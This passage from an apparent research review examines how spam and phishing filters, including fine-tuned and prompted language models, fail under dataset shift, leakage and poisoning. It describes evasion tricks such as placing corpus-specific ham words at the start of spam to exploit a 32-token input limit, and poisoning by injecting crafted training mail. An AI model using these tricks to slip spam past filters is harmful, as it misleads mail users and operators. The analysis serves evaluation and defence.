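In the first mailbox, training on old ham and new spam gave much worse results than training on old ham and old spam, even though half the data was newer. The filter had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. It missed almost no spam but flagged a rapidly growing share of the ham, even when the training ham was only a month or two older than the spam.

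To find out how, they trained the same filter to tell new mail from old and looked at the features it relied on most. Removing the explicit dates from the headers had made no measurable difference, because the filter could use many other clues:

- the offset for daylight saving time
- the names and software versions of mail servers
- message IDs generated from the clock
- dates in quoted replies
- phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year"

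With all of these clues removed, a filter trained on old spam and new ham worked almost as well as one trained on all-new mail. Removing the headers altogether also stopped the filter from learning the mail's age, but it made the overall error roughly ten times higher.

An operator who adds this month's spam from a honeypot to an old public corpus of ham repeats the experiment. Enron-Spam has the same flaw, since its ham is from around 2001 and some of its spam is from 2004 and 2005.

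### Public mail and private inboxes

Organisations that run mail servers usually have no labels from their users, so their filters have to learn from sources such as newsgroup messages and spam traps, and then work on individual inboxes. Bickel (2006), in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*, gave this lack of labels as the reason for a competition on personalised spam filtering.

Contestants in the main task received 4,000 labelled messages and three users' inboxes of 2,500 unlabelled messages each. A second task provided only 100 labelled messages and fifteen inboxes of 400 messages each. The organisers had converted every message to numerical features, so nobody could gain an advantage by processing the headers better.

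Pfahringer's *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* reports tests of standard methods on the practice data. In cross-validation on the 4,000 labelled messages, naive Bayes had an error of 3.1% and a support vector machine 0.95%. On another mailbox, the errors were 51.2% and 20.6%. He suggests that the filters had relied on features that worked in one mailbox but not the other, which can easily happen with more than a hundred thousand features and only 4,000 messages.

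His remedy had two steps. For each message in the inbox, he trained a new filter using only the features that message contained, usually a few hundred. He then adjusted the verdicts so that similar messages in the inbox tended to get the same label. The second step improved the ranking of messages much more than it improved accuracy. The whole procedure took about 90 minutes per mailbox on a PC of the time.

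Bickel and Scheffer, in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering Based on Biased Samples*, also used the unlabelled inbox, but to correct for the difference between public mail and the user's own. This worked better than assuming that the two were alike, and sharing information between users worked better than either one filter for everyone or a separate filter for each person. Both remedies learn from live mail, some of which spammers write, so they give an attacker some influence over training even though the mail is unlabelled.

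### Words that identify the corpus

The weights of a trained filter show what it has learned about its corpus. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained a logistic regression filter on 53,973 emails from three public datasets, one of which included Enron mail. It got 95.4% of the test messages right. These were some of its strongest features, where a positive weight counts towards phishing and a negative one towards ham:

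| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| http | 7.1 |
| remove | 5.9 |
| enron | −5.4 |
| vince | −4.9 |
| click | 4.2 |
| language | −4.2 |
| schedule | −4.0 |
| houston | −3.4 |

"Enron", "Vince" and "Houston" come from one company's correspondence. If "enron" has a TF-IDF value of 0.2 in a message, its weight lowers the log-odds of phishing by about 1.1, which divides the odds by three. The word hardly ever occurs in a hospital's inbox, so it rarely helps the filter recognize legitimate mail there. A phisher can easily add it to a message, and anyone who downloads the corpus can find out which words to add.

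The 95.4% doesn't reflect this problem because Chakravorty and colleagues split the combined data at random. The test messages therefore also included Enron mail, and "enron" was a good sign of ham among them too. They acknowledge the bias and suggest removing such words before training. That would help with names, but a word such as "schedule" could be a sign of ham in any office or only at Enron, and it's impossible to tell which from the corpus alone.

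Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, shows how the same problem can make a filter look stable over time. He combined one fixed set of Enron ham with Guenter spam from each year from 2000 to 2016, trained a filter on each year and tested it on the others. The filter trained on spam from 2000 got much worse after 2001, possibly because he had little spam from that year, but the filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period.

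The ham was the same Enron mail in every year, so a filter could do well by recognising Enron. The strongest signs of ham in a model trained on all the years included the names "dave" and "daren", even though he had removed some words that he thought would bias the result. Many of the strongest signs of spam were the names of character encodings, such as one used for Japanese. Spammers may have adopted these to evade filters, but he notes that the Enron mail may be too old to contain them.

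Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, report that a classifier trained on Enron mail also failed to transfer to emails about running buildings and equipment. But they generated those emails from templates, so this is weaker evidence than a test on real mail.

### A 1% limit on false positives

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement, although it covers phishing and not spam in general. Its example is an organisation, such as a hospital, that wants a filter to flag at most 1% of its legitimate mail but has no labelled ham of its own, and so has to choose the threshold using public mail.

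Their main experiment used Nazario, a collection of phishing emails from 2004 to 2007, with ham from SpamAssassin. They trained several detectors on part of this mail and set each threshold so that 1% of the held-back ham scored above it. With about 400 held-back ham messages, the threshold sits just below the four highest scores. They then ran the detectors on DataPhish 2025, a recent corpus, and repeated everything with five different splits.

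Two of the detectors used logistic regression, one on TF-IDF features and one on embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to represent a text. A third compared each message with its nearest neighbours among known phishing and ham messages.

| Detector | FPR, 1% limit | Phishing caught | FPR, strictest threshold | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 22.9% | 98.2% | 13.6% | 94.3% |
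| Embeddings, logistic regression | 20.2% | 99.7% | 8.9% | 97.4% |
| Embeddings, neighbours of both classes | 22.5% | 100.0% | 10.9% | 97.1% |
| TF-IDF, phishing neighbours only | 4.5% | 79.8% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| CyberCane | 5.4% | 86.4% | 1.2% | 77.3% |
| Prompted language model (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 22.5% |

The first three detectors exceeded the limit about twentyfold. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Even at the "strictest threshold", which is set above the score of every held-back ham message, these detectors flagged 9% to 14% of the new ham. The classifier that used embeddings exceeded the limit nearly as badly as the one that used word counts, even though the embeddings come from a language model with broad pretraining.

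An FPR of 20% would be high enough for an attacker who wanted to make a filter useless by getting ham blocked, but here it occurred without an attack. An operator who sees many false positives from a newly installed filter should suspect the calibration mail before suspecting poisoning.

Three quarters of DataPhish is machine-written rewrites of human emails, so it is an unusual stand-in for a real inbox. But two other experiments suggest that the change in ham caused the overrun, not the machine-written text. When Hakim and colleagues switched from human-written to machine-written phishing and kept the ham the same, no detector's FPR exceeded 1.2%. When they instead changed the ham from one old corpus to another and kept the phishing the same, with no DataPhish mail involved, the better of the two logistic regression detectors flagged 7.6% to 58.4% of the ham in four of the six pairings.

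### Why the ranking held up better than the threshold

Suppose that old ham mostly scores below 0.2, with 1% of it above 0.4, and that phishing scores around 0.9. New ham lacks words such as "enron" that pulled the scores of old ham down, so it drifts towards the middle, and 20% of it now scores above 0.4. Most of it is still well below the phishing. The order is nearly intact, but a threshold of 0.4 is now far too low. (These numbers are invented.)

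Hakim and colleagues checked this by choosing thresholds on the DataPhish mail itself, which an operator without labels could not do. Ordinary detectors ranked a random phishing email above a random ham email 98% to 99% of the time. They conclude that the fault lay in the threshold rather than the ranking.

That is mostly right, but the ranking did get worse at low false positive rates, where it matters most. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the new ham, the three ordinary detectors caught 66% to 74% of the phishing, while detectors trained on DataPhish caught 86% to 94% at about the same false positive rate. Even a perfect correction of the threshold would therefore leave much of the loss in detection.

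The choice of calibration mail made an enormous difference, as these FPRs on DataPhish at a nominal 1% show:

| Source of the old ham | TF-IDF, logistic regression | Embeddings, logistic regression | CyberCane | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| CEAS 2008 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ling-Spam | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 1.3% |

CEAS has the broadest mix of mail, and Ling-Spam, which comes from a single academic list, has the narrowest. The direction of transfer also mattered. Detectors calibrated on DataPhish and moved to the old corpora stayed within the limit on average. The distance d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is the same in both directions, so an operator who estimated it could not have used it to tell which direction was harmless and which was disastrous.

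Unlabelled live mail can help set the threshold. Hakim and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail, treated the lower one as ham and set the threshold accordingly. On DataPhish, this left the best ordinary detector at 5.0% after SpamAssassin training and 8.3% after CEAS training. In the tests between old corpora, the best ordinary detector was at 0.2% to 3.4%. The method takes little effort and is worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee the target. Labelled ham from the organisation works best. When training, calibration and test mail all came from the same corpus, the ordinary detectors stayed near 1% and generally caught the most phishing.

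### Scoring by resemblance to known phishing

CyberCane, the system that Hakim and colleagues propose, leaves ham out of the score. It compares the embedding of a message with those of known phishing emails and takes the three closest. If σ₁ is the highest similarity and σ̄ the average of the three, the main part of the score is

$$n = 0.65\,\sigma_1 + 0.35\,\bar{\sigma}.$$

Simple rules about links, senders and urgent language can raise the score but never lower it. The filter uses ham only to set the threshold, so changing the ham corpus moves the threshold but doesn't change any scores.

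This reduced the FPR from around 20% to 5.4%, but it also reduced the share of phishing caught from nearly all to 86%. The version with TF-IDF in place of embeddings had a similar FPR, 4.5%, so the improvement comes from ignoring ham and not from the language model. The embeddings add the ability to recognise reworded attacks. When the phishing changed from human-written to machine-written, CyberCane caught 88% and the TF-IDF version only 27%.

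An FPR of 5.4% is still more than five times the limit. Scoring each message by its most suspicious passage of about 500 characters, instead of as a whole, lowered the FPR to 2.7%, and to 9.9% with Ling-Spam calibration. It also made phishing harder to hide in innocent text, which had been easier when whole emails were compared.

The approach probably won't work for spam filtering. When Hakim and colleagues tested the system on ordinary spam as well as phishing, it caught only 14.6% of the unwanted mail, because most spam does not resemble phishing. An index of known spam might do better, but spam covers so many subjects that the index could also match a lot of legitimate mail.

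### The prompted language models

As a baseline, Hakim and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b each email, with personal details removed, and asked for the probability that it was phishing. The model received no labelled mail, so the old corpora affected only the threshold. Its FPR stayed between 0.7% and 1.3% for all three sources of ham, including Ling-Spam, on which every other filter had failed. But it caught only 44% to 66% of the phishing. With the model's own cut-off instead of a calibrated one, it flagged 6.0% to 8.4% of the ham.

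A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, did much better. At its own cut-off it flagged 0.2% of the ham and caught 83.7% of the phishing, more than CyberCane could catch at a false positive rate of 1%. It took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane on a local machine. Both prompted models are open-weight and well behind the best current ones, so these results are more likely to understate than overstate what prompting can do.

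Language models' results on DataPhish call for caution because some of the test emails may be in the models' pretraining data. Much of the human-written phishing in DataPhish overlaps with the Nazario corpus, which has been public for many years. Hakim and colleagues removed test emails that resembled the detectors' training mail, but it is hard to do the same for a language model's pretraining data.

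### Copies shared by training and test mail

An earlier version of the CyberCane study had a related problem. DataPhish contains four versions of each email, one written by a person and three rewritten by a language model. The study split the emails at random, so 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails (96%) had another version in the training mail. Its detector caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version in training and 82.1% of those that didn't. The second figure is rough because only 89 test emails had no other version in training, but the overall result of 99.1% was clearly too high.

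Leakage occurs when information about the test messages gets into training, so the test partly measures memorization. To prevent this, Hakim and colleagues grouped duplicates, near-duplicates and rewrites of the same email and kept each group on one side of the split. The 12,300 emails formed only 2,699 independent groups. Leakage also occurred between corpora. In a typical split, 602 of DataPhish's 900 phishing test emails belonged to groups that nearly duplicated something in the older training mail. Removing them lowered the share of phishing caught but did not change the problem with the false positive rate.

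Randomly splitting a corpus can put copies of the same message in both the training and test sets. Spam corpora are especially prone to this because spammers send the same message many times. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) describes a surge in the Guenter archive in 2006, when one trap accepted mail for any address at its domain and collected mostly duplicates. A random split of that year's spam would put many copies in both sets.

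Random splits also let a filter train on mail that arrived after the messages it has to classify. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, which introduced Enron-Spam, kept the messages of each class in their original order so that researchers could imitate a real inbox. Tenfold cross-validation loses this benefit, because in most rounds the training mail includes messages newer than the test messages.

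Leakage makes the within-corpus scores too high, which may explain part of the drop between corpora. Shared sources can also make cross-corpus scores too high, as they probably did for the Enron-trained filters on the Guenter spam.

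## Tests of language-model filters on mail they were not trained on

A language-model filter might lose less accuracy than a classical one on unfamiliar mail, because its pretraining covers far more words than any mail corpus. Early comparisons could not test this because their training and test messages came from the same corpus.

One example is the work of Labonne and Moran (2023), in *Spam-T5*. They compared three fine-tuned language models with six classical methods on Enron-Spam, Ling-Spam, SpamAssassin and the SMS Spam Collection. Their measure was F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, with recall R, the share of spam that the filter catches:

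$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

When trained on 80% of each corpus, the best language model averaged 0.97, and the best classical method, a support vector machine, averaged about 0.95. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine both scored 1.00 on Ling-Spam, and a method based on decision trees scored highest on SpamAssassin.

The gap between language models and classical methods was much wider with little training mail. With 32 labelled messages, the best language model averaged 0.86 and the best classical method 0.59. With 256 messages, the figures were 0.94 and 0.86. The language model's advantage with few examples is useful to an operator who can label a few dozen recent messages from its own inboxes. But these tests measure how quickly a model learns a corpus, not how well it then filters mail from a different one.

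### BERT and GPT-2 on other corpora

Tang and Li tested the carrying over directly. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on Enron-Spam, Ling-Spam or the SMS collection, then ran each filter on the other two. On held-back messages from their own collection, the six filters got 97.9% to 99.7% right. These are the results elsewhere, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-2 accuracy | GPT-2 FPR | GPT-2 FNR | BERT accuracy | BERT FPR | BERT FNR |
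|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | Enron-Spam | 78.3 | 11.1 | 32.2 | 70.4 | 40.1 | 19.3 |
| Enron-Spam | Ling-Spam | 76.2 | 27.5 | 6.1 | 86.2 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| Ling-Spam | SMS | 70.9 | 32.2 | 9.4 | 28.4 | 82.6 | 0.0 |
| Enron-Spam | SMS | 38.0 | 71.2 | 2.0 | 30.8 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| SMS | Ling-Spam | 78.8 | 11.5 | 67.4 | 27.7 | 81.7 | 27.6 |
| SMS | Enron-Spam | 53.7 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 36.6 | 57.2 |

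A filter that labeled every message ham would get 83% of Ling-Spam and 87% of the SMS collection right. Of the eight results on those two collections, only BERT's 86.2% on Ling-Spam is higher than the all-ham score for the same collection. Enron-Spam is about half spam, so the filters trained on text messages did little better there than random guessing.

Tang and Li conclude that a filter trained on email handles text messages better than one trained on text messages handles email, because emails contain more information. Their table supports this only for missed spam. After training on email, BERT missed no SMS spam but flagged about 80% of the legitimate text messages.

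The results also changed a great deal during training. After one pass through Enron-Spam, GPT-2 classified 76.9% of the text messages correctly. After the second pass, it classified only 38.0% correctly, although its accuracy on Enron mail rose from 98.4% to 98.8%, so an operator checking only the Enron score would have missed the drop. On Ling-Spam, the second pass lowered GPT-2 from 85.9% to 76.2% and raised BERT from 73.9% to 86.2%, putting BERT ahead. Tang and Li presented the study as work in progress and give one result for each setting, so differences of ten points between the two models mean little. But the fall from 98% or more on Enron mail to much lower accuracy on the other data is too large and too consistent to be an accident of training.

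### Why this is shift and what a poisoning test would need

These tests measure dataset shift, although Tang and Li call them data poisoning attacks, because nobody tampered with the training mail. A poisoning experiment needs to compare a clean filter with a poisoned one that is otherwise the same. A researcher could train one BERT on Ling-Spam and another on Ling-Spam plus 1% of messages written by an attacker. Any consistent difference between the two filters on the same test mail would be the effect of the poison. The researcher would also have to say what the attacker knows and whether the attacker sets the labels.

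Testing a clean filter and a poisoned one on both Ling-Spam and Enron mail would show whether distribution shift makes poisoning worse. If poisoning raised the false positive rate by two percentage points on Ling-Spam and by thirty on Enron mail, that would be direct evidence for the interaction that the formal analyses predict. Tang and Li tested only clean filters, so their experiment provides only the baseline for this comparison.

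### Beside the classical filters

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues ran their classical filters on two of the same pairs of corpora. Here are the versions with TF-IDF next to the language models, again in percent:

| Filter | Ling-Spam to Enron-Spam, accuracy | FPR | Enron-Spam to Ling-Spam, accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 81.8 | 11.5 | 92.0 | 9.0 |
| Support vector machine | 80.9 | 13.0 | 63.6 | 41.5 |
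| GPT-2 | 78.3 | 11.1 | 76.2 | 27.5 |
| BERT | 70.4 | 40.1 | 86.2 | 13.4 |

Naive Bayes was the most accurate filter both when trained on Ling-Spam and tested on Enron-Spam and when the two were swapped. But the version that used plain word counts classified only 62.7% of Enron-Spam messages correctly after training on Ling-Spam, worse than either language model. Changing how naive Bayes weighs words affected accuracy more than replacing it with GPT-2.

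The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams prepared the mail differently. They used different versions of Enron-Spam, but this matters little, because the first naive Bayes figure would fall by about a point with Tang and Li's even split of ham and spam. Input length probably matters more. The classical filters used the whole message, minus web addresses, numbers and very common words, while BERT and GPT-2 had only the first 32 tokens. A longer input might have helped the language models, or given them more of the corpus's quirks to learn. There is no sign here that pretraining protected these two small models from shift, but a fair test would give every filter the same text.

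### Eleven words at the top of a message

The 32-token limit also affects how to interpret Tang and Li's other experiment, which tested evasion. To find words that would make spam pass as ham, they used a support vector machine as a stand-in for the target. They adjusted the word features of spam messages until the stand-in classified them as ham, listed the words whose values had changed the most, and kept those that occurred only in ham.

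This gave 11 words for Enron-Spam and 23 for Ling-Spam. The Ling-Spam list includes "grammar", "phonetic" and "workshop". The Enron list includes "enrononline", the company's trading website, and "kaminski" and "lokay", the surnames of two of the six employees whose mail makes up the corpus's ham. Tang and Li inserted the words into spam, either as a bare list or worked into a sentence or two, and gave the result to BERT and GPT-2. These are the FNRs on Enron-Spam, in percent:

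| Where the words go | GPT-2, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| At the start | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| After the first sentence | 32.8 | 49.8 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| After the second sentence | 25.0 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 23.2 |
| After the third sentence | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| At the end | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

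Ling-Spam showed the same pattern, with an FNR of 100% at the start and 4% to 10% at the end.

Tang and Li attribute the failure to the way a language model interprets later text based on earlier text. That could be true of GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, but BERT uses the context on both sides of each word and failed just as completely.

A simpler explanation is the filter's input limit of 32 tokens. Language models split rare names into several tokens, so a word like "reactionsnet", another on the Enron list, may take up three or four. Eleven such words could fill most of the input, and the 23 Ling-Spam words or either set of sentences could fill all of it. The filter would receive hardly any of the spam if the ham words came first, and would never receive the ham words if they came at the end of a longer message. This would account for the failure at the start, the gradual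 decline and the near-normal result at the end, but it is an inference from the settings, and Tang and Li do not discuss it.

Repeating the test with several hundred tokens per message, which both models accept, would show whether the inference is right. If it is, the 100% is due more to cutting messages short than to the language models themselves. Cutting them short would still be a practical weakness, since operators may well do it to save computing time. A spammer who knows the limit could push the sales pitch beyond it with any innocent text.

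### Style as a sign of ham

Larger models can also learn the peculiarities of a corpus. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Mistral model, each with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on Enron-Spam and another on a mixture of Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and newer phishing mail.

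Bobe and colleagues report that Llama's F1 fell from 0.78 when trained on Enron mail to 0.66 when trained on mixed mail, and treat this as a failure to generalise. But they tested each version on the same kind of mail it was trained on, so the mixed test may only have been harder. The scores are also strangely low. The three models classified 64% to 81% of Enron mail correctly after training on it, while Tang and Li's much smaller BERT classified 98.9% correctly. Part of the reason may be that Bobe and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with the expected word as an error.

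The Gemma model trained with the mixture had the best score, 91% accuracy. But an analysis of single verdicts using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word moved a verdict, showed that the model treated a formal, professional style as evidence of ham. In one case it passed a security newsletter that the corpus labels as spam, because phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR".

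Treating a businesslike tone as a sign of ham is the same mistake as treating "enron" as one, but it is harder to fix because an operator can delete names from the training mail but not its tone. Phishers can now use any chatbot to write in a businesslike tone.

Bobe and colleagues also used the Gemma model to look for wrong labels. For 17% of the emails in Enron-Spam, Gemma gave a different label with high confidence. They suggest that noisy labels made their models generalise worse, but warn that people still need to check these cases. BERT's 98.9% score makes it doubtful that so many labels are wrong, because no filter could match 99% of held-back labels if 17% of them were random mistakes. Most of the disagreements are probably Gemma's errors.

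### Training on eight corpora at once

Combining corpora is one remedy when a single corpus is too narrow. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) merged eight collections, including SpamAssassin, CEAS 2008 and three TREC corpora, into a set of 341,750 messages. Two of the eight contain machine-written mail.

AURA is a filter with two stages. A classical classifier first scores the links in a message. If its confidence is high, AURA uses that result. If its confidence is low, or the message has no links, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scores up to 256 tokens of the text. If both stages produce a score, AURA averages them.

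For the test on outside mail, Berjawi and colleagues used phishing from the Nazario collection and spam from the Guenter archive, both from 2015 to 2025, and added an equal number of ham messages from Enron. F1 fell only slightly:

| Version | Mail from the training sources | Nazario phishing and Enron ham | Guenter spam and Enron ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Text only | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
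| Full system | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

A loss of about four points is far smaller than any in Tang and Li's table, and broad training mail is a plausible reason. The test was also much easier than it looks. All of its ham is Enron mail, and the training data includes the TREC 2005 corpus, which also has ham from Enron, so the filter had already learned what this company's mail looks like. Some of the test phishing may have been in the training data too, since PhishFuzzer, one of the machine-written collections, includes real messages from Nazario alongside rewritten ones. Berjawi and colleagues removed duplicates when they merged the training corpora, but they don't mention checking the test mail for near-copies of training messages.

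Even so, the full system flagged a lot of ham. Its precision and recall on the Guenter test were 93.6% and 95.1%. With equal amounts of ham and spam, the FPR is

$$\text{FPR} = R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) = 0.951\left(\frac{1}{0.936} - 1\right) \approx 6.5\%.$$

The same calculation for the Nazario test gives 5.5%. Both figures are too high for an operator aiming for 1%. Recent ham from an unfamiliar organisation could well be harder to classify than Enron's.

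In Berjawi and colleagues' results by year, the Nazario score peaked at 0.979 for 2017 and stayed below 0.94 from 2022 on, with a low of 0.925 for 2025. They attribute the decline partly to phishers using language models. Since all the ham is old, the yearly figures reflect changes in phishing and spam only. They did not train a classical filter on the same eight corpora, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to DistilBERT and how much to the variety of the mail.

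### Old and new text messages

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of filter under concept drift concerns text messages, which have no headers and little context. For *SpaLLM-Guard*, researchers at Macquarie University assembled 67,018 messages from 2012 to 2023 and tested models on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. They tried each model with an instruction alone, with random examples of spam in the prompt, and with examples they had chosen for that model. They also fine-tuned three models. The accuracies, in percent, were:

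| Model | Instruction only | Random examples | Best chosen examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8 | 87.4 | 97.2 | – |
| DeepSeek, 236B | 91.9 | 83.4 | 95.1 | – |
| Mixtral, 8×7B | 87.4 | 74.2 | 89.3 | 98.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 80.4 | 52.4 | 74.3 | – |
| Llama 2, 70B | 72.1 | 79.4 | 89.0 | 94.8 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 55.1 | 51.0 | 85.7 | 92.1 |

Given the same instruction, GPT-4 flagged 0.2% of the ham and missed 14.3% of the spam, while the larger Llama 2 flagged 52.6% of the ham and missed 1.6% of the spam. Random examples made five of the six models worse. The chosen examples worked much better, but the researchers picked them after studying each model's mistakes and kept trying new ones until accuracy stopped rising, so the scores in that column overstate the models' accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly further, to 97.6%, when it was prompted to reason step by step.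 All of these models are now old, and current ones may depend less on the choice of examples.

For the drift test, the researchers trained filters on the old SMS Spam Collection and tested them on spam that people had reported between 2020 and 2023:

| Filter | Accuracy on the old collection | Accuracy on the newer test | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.7 | 53.5 | 0.3 | 92.8 |
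| Random forest | 100.0 | 57.5 | 0.2 | 84.8 |
| LightGBM | 99.3 | 62.5 | 1.6 | 73.4 |
| Convolutional network | 99.3 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | – | 90.4 | 0.3 | 18.9 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned, with five recent examples | – | 96.2 | 0.5 | 7.2 |

Random forest and LightGBM both combine many decision trees. The convolutional network is a neural network that was not pretrained. Mixtral missed about a fifth of the new spam, while the others missed between 71% and 93%. Adding five recent spam messages to the prompt reduced Mixtral's misses by more than half, with no further training.

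This is the strongest evidence so far that a language-model filter can withstand drift better than a classical one. The experiment has several flaws, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. In the paper's table, a second neural network has exactly the same figures as the convolutional one in every column, before and after the drift, which looks like a copying error. The classical filters did not get the five recent messages, although so few would hardly have changed their word weights. The paper also omits the age of the ham in the newer test. If it came from the same period as the training ham, the low FPRs are weak evidence of how the filters would treat present-day ham. Only the spam would then have changed, which would also explain why these filters missed spam while the email filters in other tests mostly flagged too much ham.

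Pretraining alone does not explain Mixtral's lead. *SpaLLM-Guard* cites another team's test in which BERT, which is also pretrained, fell from 99.0% to 60.3% on recent spam after training on the same old collection. The network without pretraining fell about as far. Mixtral is much larger than BERT and about five years newer. Its labelled messages were old, but its pretraining text probably included discussions of early-2020s scams, and perhaps some of the test messages. This newer knowledge still benefits an operator, but it will not cover scams that appear after the model's pretraining ends, so a filter that uses Mixtral will also become outdated.

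The researchers also altered 300 of the spam messages by adding spaces, swapping letters or inserting invisible characters. For every type of change, GPT-4 caught at least 98.7% of them and the fine-tuned Mixtral at least 97.4%. But GPT-4 had caught 98.7% of the same 300 messages before any alteration, and only 85.7% of the full set from which the researchers had drawn them at random. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the prompt or some other setting had probably changed between the two tests. The 300 messages also contained no ham, so a model that flagged nearly everything would look robust.

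Filters that people can install also miss more spam than published results suggest. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three messaging apps, several text-filtering services and open-weight spam models in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They sent the apps messages from a new SIM card so that the apps could not use the sender's history to identify spam. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam, whereas research papers often report that their classifiers miss less than 1%.

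### Two newer models on private mail

Mail from private inboxes is usually the closest researchers can get to live mail. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, collected 300 emails from volunteers' personal and corporate inboxes, with equal numbers of phishing, spam and legitimate messages. They added 3,000 emails from public corpora and had a language model rewrite every message in six ways. Berjawi and colleagues used the resulting collection of 23,100 emails, called PhishFuzzer, in training.

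Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro then sorted all the emails into phishing, spam and "valid" (the study's term for ham), without examples or fine-tuning. Given only the subject and body, Gemini was about equally accurate on private and public mail, while Qwen was noticeably less accurate on private mail. Rewriting the emails lowered Qwen's accuracy and slightly raised Gemini's.

Both models were much better at recognising phishing than spam:

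| Error | Qwen, text only | Gemini, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing called valid | 1,190 | 33 |
| Valid mail called phishing | 29 | 398 |
| Spam called valid | 5,419 | 4,930 |

There were somewhat under 8,000 messages of each kind. Qwen labelled about 15% of the phishing as valid. Gemini labelled almost none of it as valid, but it labelled about 5% of the valid mail as phishing. Both labelled around two thirds or more of the spam as valid. Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut Gemini's false phishing alarms from 398 to 215, but the share of spam labelled correctly fell from 29% to 25% for Gemini and from 25% to 19% for Qwen.

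This failure comes mostly from differing definitions of spam. An advertisement from a real shop contains no deception, so whether it is spam depends on whether the recipient wanted it. Even a very capable model may be unable to determine that from the text alone. This is closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, because the model interprets the message correctly but applies a different rule from the person who labelled it. Some labelled mail from the organisation, or a clear statement of its policy in the prompt, would probably help more than a stronger model. Good results on phishing, such as those of the prompted models in the CyberCane study, therefore do not carry over to spam in general.

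### Public corpora in the pretraining data

Toth and colleagues interpret Qwen's lower accuracy on private mail as a sign of data contamination, meaning that the public test messages were in its pretraining data. That is quite possible. The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text from 2020, includes the Enron emails. Many web copies of public corpora are spreadsheets with the label next to each message, so a model could have processed both a test message and its label.

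The comparison of private and public mail does not prove that the models memorised the public messages. Recent private messages may be harder to classify than old public ones, and 300 of them make a small sample. Gemini's steady score rules out neither explanation, because a stronger model could have memorised the public mail and still handle the private mail well. Qwen's drop on rewritten messages could result from memorising the originals or from sensitivity to wording.

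Pretraining on a message also does not guarantee that a model will classify it correctly. Before fine-tuning, the three models that Bobe and colleagues tested classified 49% to 56% of Enron-Spam correctly, close to what guessing would achieve, although their developers could have included Enron mail in the pretraining data. Pretraining on messages without labels may do little to help a model classify them.

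The risk also varies with the model. The original BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, so leaked mail probably did not affect Tang and Li's BERT results or those of the DistilBERT in AURA. Developers of newer models rarely list their training data, but a researcher can give a model the first half of a test message and check whether it continues word for word. An exact continuation is good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one proves little. Testing on unpublished mail, or on mail newer than the model, is safer, but few research groups have more than a few hundred such messages with reliable labels.

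## Poisoning experiments on classical filters

By 2006, critics commonly argued that spammers could poison filters such as SpamBayes by putting random words into spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) cites a white paper from the mail-security company Postini, which claimed that the extra words would first help spam get through, then cause false positives when users corrected the filter and it learned those words as signs of spam. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues tested how much ham a filter would block after learning from such messages. Their test compared a clean filter with a poisoned one on the same mail, unlike the tests across corpora.

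### The attacker's position

In this scenario, an organisation runs SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker sends messages that end up in the training set. The attacker can write anything in the body but has little control over the headers, and the filter always learns these messages as spam, which is the correct label.

The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail (ham). A spammer might do this to annoy users into turning the filter off. A company bidding for a contract might want its rivals' bids to go to the spam folder.

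Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who could get messages labelled as ham would be more dangerous, because the filter would let spam through. A follow-up chapter, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added an attack that does get spam into the inbox.

### The dictionary attack

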